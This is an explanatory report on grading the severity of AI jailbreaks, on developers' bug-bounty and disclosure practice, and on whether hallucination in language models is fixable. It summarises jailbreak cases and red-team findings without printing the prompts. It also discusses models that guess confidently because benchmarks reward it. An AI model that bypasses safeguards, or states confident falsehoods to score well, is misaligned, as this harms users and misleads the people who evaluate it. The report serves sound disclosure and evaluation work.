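Anthropic and the government had argued for weeks without an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

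Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain (G) is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth (B) is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization (W) is how little effort and skill with chatbots someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. Discoverability (D) is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The rules for combining the scores are:

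- If G = 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops.
- Otherwise, the total G + B + W + D determines a provisional level.
- Assessors may raise that level if it seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point means a jailbreak is several times worse in some respect, because adding points then amounts to multiplying those factors. But Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the totals are only a rough guide to severity.

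CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's criteria but cover all kinds of harm, not only hacking, and CNAS doesn't combine them into a score.

| What the scale asks | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the user gain? | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether it was already available |
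| How widely does the jailbreak work? | Breadth: the number of offensive tasks | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or several fields |
| How long a task does it survive? | No separate criterion | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or a long task done autonomously |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

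The depth axis is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one answer before the safeguards recover helps an attacker less than one that lasts through hours of autonomous work, and Anthropic's criteria capture this difference only indirectly. But CNAS has no rule for a jailbreak that rates high on one axis and low on another, so a developer and an official could accept all four ratings and still disagree about what to do. Amazon's technique, for example, was widely known by mid-June because the press had described it, but it had unlocked little that other models couldn't provide.

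In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026) describes it in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* as a rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

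### One jailbreak, different scores

Anthropic illustrates its scale by imagining a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell at different times. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a component used by many Java programs, became public in December 2021.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain was large and the jailbreak severe. The other criteria depend on the technique. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, and if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential, it also scores 0 for discoverability. The total could then be modest even though the flaw exposed much of the internet to attack. But Anthropic's rules let assessors raise the level when a single output is serious enough to demand a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

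Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so an attacker no longer gains anything from the jailbreak, even though the model does the same thing as before. The capability gain is therefore 0, which makes the jailbreak CJS-0 even if everyone knows the technique and it works on the first try.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives other examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a database attack taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

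If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass also has no capability gain and belongs at CJS-0. That result would support Anthropic's side of the dispute, and Anthropic wrote the scale. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but the result depends entirely on the first score. If officials had shown that the technique could make Fable find flaws that other models can't, the gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count. The scale is useful here because it replaces a quarrel over whether a jailbreak is "narrow" or "dangerous" with a question that someone could test.

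### Where the scores depend on judgment

Capability gain has the most influence on the result and needs the most judgment. Assessors can run other models on the same task, as Anthropic did, but they have to choose the models and the task. They also have to decide whether an answer would significantly speed up an expert, and they have to lower the score if the technique produces many wrong answers that only an expert could sort out. The baseline also changes when new models come out. If a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model become less severe on this scale, even though the overall risk has not fallen.

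Breadth is easier to measure, because testers can count the tasks on which a technique works. They still have to decide what counts as a separate task, and a technique that fails on their sample might work on other tasks. Testers can also count the attempts and hours an attack takes, though a specialist will need fewer than a beginner. Whether a technique is already public is mostly a matter of fact. But Anthropic also gives the full discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public", and people will disagree about which techniques qualify. The score can change suddenly if someone posts the technique online.

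Assessors rely entirely on judgment when deciding whether to raise a level. They can't lower the provisional level, so a developer can't persuade them to reduce a bad result after the scoring. But the rule doesn't prevent them from being too lenient and scoring capability gain as zero, which ends the scoring before the other criteria count.

A formula can remove some of this discretion. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses in AI models, calculates a score from 0 to 10:

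Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, BM is the share of tested models it affects, RT reflects the range of subjects it works on, and FD reflects the quality of the harmful answers. Suppose a jailbreak works on one of six vendors and one of ten models, with full marks for range and quality. It would score 10 × (0.042 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 6.6. The same technique would score 10 if it worked on every model.

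0DIN's formula is a sensible way to rank techniques by how many products they threaten, but it would have helped little with Fable. Officials feared a bypass of one unusually capable model, and the formula gives a lower score to a technique that works on only one model. Anthropic's scale gives more weight to abilities that no other model offers. The arithmetic in 0DIN's formula is objective, but the choice of weights reflects a view about which dangers matter most.

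Context can matter more than any of these scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is a far bigger risk in a model that controls a company's computer systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It argues that the security industry neglected context with CVSS, using a flaw's theoretical severity to decide what to repair first without asking whether attackers were exploiting it or could reach the affected system. The newsletter's author helped found a project that is developing a competing scale, but the objection applies to any score that rates only the technique.

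Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust ratings from companies that assess their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says outside testers already complain that developers contest the severity of their findings. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. Such an assessment could have tested Anthropic's main claim in June, but it would have settled the public argument only if the government had also published enough of the results for others to check them.

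## Do developers treat a bypass as a bug to be reported and fixed?

Developers treat only some bypasses as bugs to be reported and fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of the jailbreaks they consider most dangerous and pay for some of those reports, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Fixes also may not last. One jailbreak reportedly worked again after a small change of wording, and another with no change.

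### How a software flaw gets fixed

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program normally tells the maker privately. The maker reproduces the flaw to confirm it, writes a patch and sends it to users. The finder then publishes the details and gets the credit. Finders usually set a deadline so that the maker can't ignore the report. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) gives 30 to 90 days as a common deadline, and adds that the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where many researchers present work on language models, have required this procedure since April 2025. Many companies also pay for reports through bug bounties.

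If a flaw affects several makers, a coordinator can contact all of them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It keeps the flaw secret for an agreed period while the makers work on fixes, then publishes an advisory, so no single company can hide the flaw indefinitely.

A private report works as well for a jailbreak as for a software bug, but a jailbreak is harder to confirm. Malicious code runs once an attacker has got it into a program, whereas a jailbreak may work for one forbidden request and fail for another. It may also fail on the second try, because a chatbot's output is partly random. The developer also has to decide whether the answer was harmful. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined a researcher's supposed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable. Anthropic said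 the others contained only general information that was already public. An older model handles flagged requests, and a tester could easily mistake its answers for Fable's.

Of the steps in handling a software bug, repair carries over least well to chatbots, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can train the model or a classifier on examples of the attack, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 dispute, but this only makes similar attacks less likely to succeed. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares such training to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in computer security. One advantage over ordinary software is that developers run most chatbots on their own servers, so a repair protects everyone at once, including people who would never have installed a patch. Open models lack this advantage,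 because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the reward programmes accept

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023 (Pringle, 2023) but excluded jailbreaks from it. On the programme's page at Bugcrowd, a company that manages such schemes, OpenAI explained that safety problems in its models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. As of July 2024, the rules also excluded problems with the content of an answer unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact". This ruled out ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong date, because they don't give anyone access to OpenAI's systems.

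It can be hard to tell a false answer from a security flaw. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes a report to OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other users' personal and health information. The information could have been a hallucination, which would earn no reward, or real, which would make the exposure a serious data breach. By Uzonyi's account, the reviewers initially mishandled the report, then reopened it, confirmed the flaw and gave it the highest priority, and the reward was $2,000.

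In March 2026 OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It pays for some harms that the older programme didn't cover, such as answers that reveal OpenAI's confidential information. But OpenAI still excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", and gives as examples bypasses that produce rude language or easily found information. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI has therefore relaxed the exclusion but kept much of the original reasoning, since these other flaws still need a distinct fix to qualify.

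OpenAI runs private programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks that don't depend on a distinct fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions, in a new chat, without triggering moderation. Defining success in advance avoids much of the argument over confirmation. OpenAI later made the programme permanent, extended it to newer models and raised the reward to $50,000.

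Anthropic has two programmes with very different terms. The first pays invited researchers for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and Anthropic announced it on the day the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. In the newsletter AI Frontiers in August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, compared these terms with other developers' rules.

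| Developer and programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | A few, case by case | Needs a direct path to harm and a distinct fix |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal ones in biology | By acceptance; paid; findings confidential |
| Anthropic, weapons programme | Those related to the four kinds of weapon | By acceptance; paid; no publication without consent |
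| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone; unpaid; publication after agreeing on timing |
| Google | None | Users can flag answers inside the product |
| SpaceXAI | None | Researchers can write to a safety email address |
| Meta | None | Covers conventional security flaws only |

Google's reason, which resembles OpenAI's from 2023, is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both positions could be right, since a developer might block a known class quickly and still need years to deal with the underlying weakness. But the need for long-term work is a poor reason to refuse a report that would let the developer block a class of jailbreaks.

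Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools, which did not confirm that anyone had received the report and left no room to explain a method that works on many requests. SpaceXAI states in its rules that "model issues are out of scope for this program" and refers researchers to the email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

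Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cyber programme is more open than its weapons programme because of outside pressure after the government's order. The timing supports this, though there may also be a safety reason. Nobody can make instructions for a weapon harmless the way a company can repair software after an attack on it becomes public.

None of these programmes clearly covers ordinary false answers. OpenAI tests new models on past complaints about factual errors, but a user who reports one wrong date has no reason to expect a confirmation, a fix or a reward.

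### Three reports and their outcomes

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (25 April 2025) applied the procedure for software flaws to two jailbreaks. One, which its finder called Inception, worked on chatbots from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The other worked on seven of them. Each jailbreak worked with almost identical wording across chatbots, so the center inferred that many chatbots share a weakness, though it considered each jailbreak of low severity on its own.

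The center had told most of the developers on 6 March, 50 days before publication. X, which then ran Grok, had 17 days' notice, less than the usual minimum. According to the advisory, various developers sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but six of its seven developer entries record that no statement had arrived. The seventh contains a reply from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture, said that the confidential details its chatbot seemed to reveal were hallucinations, and promised to keep improving its defences.

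The advisory names DeepSeek among the developers affected by Inception, but marks it "Not Affected" in the list of responses. The status of the other six is unknown. The advisory shows that the weakness was widespread, but not which companies had fixed it or how well.

In the second case, the BBC reported in June 2026 that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images with a seemingly harmless prompt. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards, according to GMX's *ChatGPT can generate sexualised and violent images*. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), Mindgard's researchers replied that small changes to the prompt could still produce disturbing images.

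Mindgard had sent OpenAI a report in May, and Malwarebytes, another security company, wrote that OpenAI had apparently not answered it by 22 June. If so, OpenAI responded faster to a journalist's question than to the private report. Mindgard gains from the publicity because its business is finding such weaknesses, but OpenAI's decision to add safeguards suggests that the finding was real. In July Mindgard said that the jailbreak also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). OpenAI's repair does not protect Grok, and the earlier publicity had not prompted SpaceXAI to fix the weakness by then.

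The third case again involves a jailbreak called Inception. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, summarises an account in IEEE Spectrum by a security researcher who had worked with CERT staff on seven jailbreaks. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer the new reports. The name and the CERT connection suggest that this is the jailbreak from the 2025 advisory.

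These two apparent failures support different readings. If OpenAI blocked one version of Mindgard's prompt and a reworded version got through, that fits the view that jailbreaks are an inherent limit. If Anthropic's repair didn't stop the original prompts, that looks much more like a defect. The researcher argues that even a basic list of blocked phrases would have stopped them. Such a list would be easy to evade, but it would have covered the prompts Anthropic already had.

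On Bugcrowd, "Resolved" means that the company has accepted a vulnerability and fixed it, but Anthropic could have closed the report after a partial repair, or repaired one model and released another without the same protection. Software engineers guard against the second problem with regression tests, which check whether old bugs have returned in a new version. Developers can easily do the same for jailbreaks by keeping every reported prompt and trying it many times on each new model, along with some reworded versions. The test can't prove that a jailbreak is gone for good, but it would catch one that still works word for word.

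### Should finders be free to publish?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers' non-disclosure agreements now protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Anthropic's programme on weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside it "without express consent". OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose chatbot has the same weakness. This is a serious drawback because one jailbreak can work on eight companies' products. The agreements also keep the public and policymakers from learning how many dangerous jailbreaks a developer has received or how long it took to fix them.

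Strict secrecy agreements can also drive people away from official channels. Researchers who refuse to sign them have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. In their article, Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

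But publishing a jailbreak gives it to people who could never have found it themselves. The danger also lasts longer than with a published flaw in ordinary software, which is of little use against users who have installed the patch. Shen and colleagues' tests on ChatGPT showed that a published jailbreak remains a starting point for new wordings. Someone who waits to publish until the developer marks a report "resolved" may therefore still release something that works.

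Keeping a jailbreak secret also has drawbacks when attackers already know it. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before AI companies close the loopholes. If an honest researcher finds the same jailbreak, quickly telling every affected developer in private would make the hoarded copy less useful, and the researcher wouldn't need to publish the method.

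Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal is mostly compatible with keeping methods secret. Agreements could keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but would allow researchers to inform governments and other affected developers. Once the problem was fixed or a set period had passed, researchers could describe their work in general terms. An independent clearing house would grade reports, coordinate repairs and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long developers take to fix them. The case for publishing these figures is strong because none of them would help anyone attack a chatbot.

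The case for publishing even a general description at a fixed deadline is weaker. A deadline puts pressure on a slow developer, but a skilled reader may need only the general idea to rebuild the attack. To reduce this risk, the clearing house could test the original jailbreak and several variations before anyone publishes, and delay the description if they still work. The delay would need a limit, or a developer could keep a finding secret by not fixing the flaw. Once the limit is reached, the clearing house could name the developer and the severity of the unrepaired jailbreak while still withholding the method.

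Parts of such a system already exist. An agreement lets members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

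## Are false answers a fault that can be fixed or a limit of the models?

Developers can prevent many false answers by training a model to decline when it is unsure, but the model will also decline some questions it would have answered correctly. Researchers have proved that models must hallucinate, but only under conditions that a chatbot doesn't have to meet. Training a model to decline does little to prevent errors that come from false or outdated training text, because the model isn't unsure when it makes them.

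### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the right season.

A person's birthday can't be inferred from their name or career, so a model has either seen the date or has to guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary and work out how often a model can be expected to get them wrong. They start from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements in a large sample of text appear exactly once, then about a fifth of further statements from the same source will be new. A model that matches the source's frequencies will also produce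 new statements about a fifth of the time. It can't tell which of these are true, and each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so nearly all of them will be false.

The argument applies only to a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make a model better calibrated. If the model gave its favoured answers too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so further training tends to reduce them.

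Kalai and Vempala's original proof left out questions and the option of saying "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds both. For arbitrary facts, it proves that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the examples answer exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives its favoured answers and their total probability in the training text.

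Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a billion examples, and a fifth of them each answer a question that no other example answers. The formula gives 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.005, so the model will be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12, and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%.

The proof assumes that every question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and that this answer can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the text. Real training text contains many mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors than the minimum the formula gives.

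Calibration matters more than any of these assumptions. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text answers 90% of such questions, that model has a δ of 0.9, and the minimum error rate the theorem guarantees drops to zero. So the theorem allows a model that never states a falsehood, as long as it doesn't imitate its training text. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable and point out that post-training already reduces it by making models less calibrated.

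*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two conclusions that the proof supports. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate if enough facts are missing from its training text, and the second is that it will do so at roughly the rate at which new facts turn up. The rate is more useful because it differs between kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what, where and why appear only once, so a calibrated model would invent about half of the posts it generates of this kind. References to published articles usually appear in several places, such as the author's website and various indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. When it does, the cause must be something else, perhaps too little capacity to store them all.

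Some other errors also look like ordinary defects. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The developer had fixed the error without making the model decline questions, though R1 needed a long chain of reasoning to get the count right.

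### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

Under that kind of marking, a guess always has a higher expected score than a blank. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher on nearly every leaderboard. A developer who trains for high scores will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

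Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each test. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. At 80% it should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this.

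Kalai and colleagues think a separate test for hallucination would not be enough, because developers would still care more about the main leaderboards. They want the penalties built into those leaderboards. They also want the target stated openly, because a model told the penalty can adjust to it, whereas a hidden penalty only favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the examiner.

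The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the paper does not test it by training one model under both kinds of marking. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that puts some of the blame on whoever designs the tests, although OpenAI still decides what to train its models for. If Kalai and colleagues are right, much of the guessing that remains after post-training is a fault, because developers could have rewarded something else.

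### What the word "inevitable" covers

The best-known argument that false answers are a limit of the models comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that turns a question into an answer. It defines a "formal world" in which a function f gives the one correct answer to every question, and it counts a model as hallucinating if any of its answers differs from f's.

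Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century. List all the models, including every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and list all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define the truth so that it contradicts each model once:

f(sᵢ) = any answer other than hᵢ(sᵢ)

The first model on the list is wrong about the first question, the second model is wrong about the second, and so on, so every model hallucinates. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. Making models larger or training them on more data doesn't help, because the list already includes those models.

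The proof is correct, but it builds f to contradict the models. It gives no reason to think that birthdays, drug doses or registration deadlines follow such a function. Xu and colleagues also list some real tasks that any model that answers quickly must fail, such as writing out every possible string of a given length, which takes exponentially long. These limits are real, but few people ask a chatbot to do such tasks.

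The definition of hallucination matters just as much because, taken literally, it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but they maintain that one that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world".

A pocket calculator shows how weak that last claim is. It can add numbers that nobody has ever added before. There is a formal world in which 3 + 8 is not 11 and the calculator is wrong, but nobody has to use it in that world. Kalai and colleagues make much the same point with an imaginary model that combines a calculator with a database of fixed questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This model would never state a falsehood, but by Xu and colleagues' formal definition it would hallucinate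 on most questions because it doesn't answer them. The two papers differ more on whether declining to answer is an error than on what models can do.

Later papers continue the disagreement. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence it produces is wrong, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure too. But a refusal is not a false statement, and a voter told "I don't know, check with your county" is harmed much less than one given last year's deadline. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the strongest position, calling hallucination inevitable for any system that learns about open-ended subjects and "pervasive rather than exceptional", because it occurs on infinitely many inputs.

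Amer and colleagues showed that a filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) similarly argues that hallucinations can become too rare to matter, even though it proves a somewhat stronger version of Xu and colleagues' theorem, in which there is a single set of truths that no model can reproduce without error.

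Xu and colleagues also accept that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model with outside sources of knowledge, such as the search engines many chatbots now have. It is therefore fair to call false answers "inevitable" for a model that learned only from examples and has to answer every question. None of these proofs sets a minimum error rate above zero for a chatbot that can look things up and decline to answer.

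### Invention as the normal output

One could also argue that false answers are neither a fault nor a limit, since a language model only ever invents plausible text, and people call it hallucination only when they wanted a fact. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples supports this. They imagine a post reporting that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a named restaurant, because the reviews said it was divine. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. If the keyboard's language model wrote the whole post by itself, the post would almost certainly be false, even though the model would have predicted every word in the same way.

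Gans, an economist who helped design the teaching chatbot All Day TA, likewise traces the errors to statistical prediction. A model that could only say that the sky is blue would never hallucinate, but nobody would use it. Many users also want models to invent things, as the demand for fiction on WildChat showed.

Some theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The full title of *Innovation* calls innovation "an almost characterization of hallucination". If that is right, a developer who tried to eliminate all invention would also lose much of what makes the models useful.

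This view explains where false answers come from, but it is a poor excuse for them. Someone who asks for a registration deadline wants a fact, and a model can usually tell that request from a request for a story. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training should stop a model from stating confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, as in fiction. The ability to invent may be inseparable from how the models work, but developers can train against using it to fill in an unknown date.

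### How often current models guess

Test results from late 2026 suggest that developers can train models very effectively against giving false answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, including law, medicine and programming. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have to answer from memory, without search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks the answers.

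The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + unanswered questions)

Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so "guessing rate" describes it better.

In November the guessing rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, listed the rise from 4% to 11% among Carbon's weaknesses.

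Astra's 59% is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has a similar rate despite its high accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, puts its accuracy at 79% and its net score at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The model with the best net score therefore guesses about as readily as Astra does.

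A low guessing rate doesn't make a model's answers more trustworthy either. In the test's first results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a guessing rate of 81%, while the small Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a guessing rate of 26%. GPT-5 was thus wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%, but Haiku was wrong less often because it answered fewer questions. If partly correct answers are left out, about 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with 58% for Haiku.

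The spread in guessing rates from 4% to 59% is still the best evidence that guessing is largely a design choice. If guessing followed from the nature of language models, leading models from the same few months should all guess at similar rates. Ignorance doesn't explain the difference, because in October Carbon had the highest net score of any model while guessing only 11% of the time. A model doesn't have to be very capable to have a low guessing rate, since the small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. Settings also affect the rate, which for Carbon is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, with the same underlying model.

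OpenAI has also reduced guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The higher rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, 59%, may not be comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis counts this test towards its overall ranking of models, and the test deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. This is close to the change Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's high ranking partly to fewer hallucinations, so at least one prominent leaderboard now gives developers a reason to train models to decline to answer when unsure. It is unknown whether Google trained Argon with this incentive in mind.

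### What declining costs

The published rates don't measure how many correct answers a model gives up by declining more often. A made-up example shows how that number can change. Suppose a model is given 100 hard questions. It assigns its best answer a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 10% on the other 20, and these probabilities exactly match how often it is right.

| The model answers | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Guessing rate |
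|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every question | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% |
| Only if more than 50% sure | 63 | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| Only if more than 75% sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, yet its guessing rate varies more than the rates of Astra and Argon do. Moving to the 50% rule removes the wildest guesses, eliminating 18 wrong answers and only two correct ones. Moving on to the 75% rule removes 12 more wrong answers but loses 18 correct ones.

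Artificial Analysis's net score would be 30 under the first rule, 46 under the next and 40 under the strictest. The middle rule scores highest because a one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. A model can therefore have a fairly high guessing rate because it is doing what the scoring rewards, so a rate of 46% or 59% doesn't by itself show that a developer has done anything wrong. For a drug dose, where a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one, the strictest rule would be better even though it leaves half the questions unanswered.

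This trade-off also appears in real models. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested ways of making three older OpenAI models abstain when they lacked evidence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, an instruction alone eliminated false answers on a set of 50 items, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. Fifty items are too few for a precise estimate, and newer models may judge better when to abstain. Gans describes the same trade-off at All Day TA, which relies heavily on the professor's own material and refuses questions that seem unrelated to the course. Even with those restrictions, its designers could not promise that it would never hallucinate, and Gans concludes that the best rate of hallucination is not zero.

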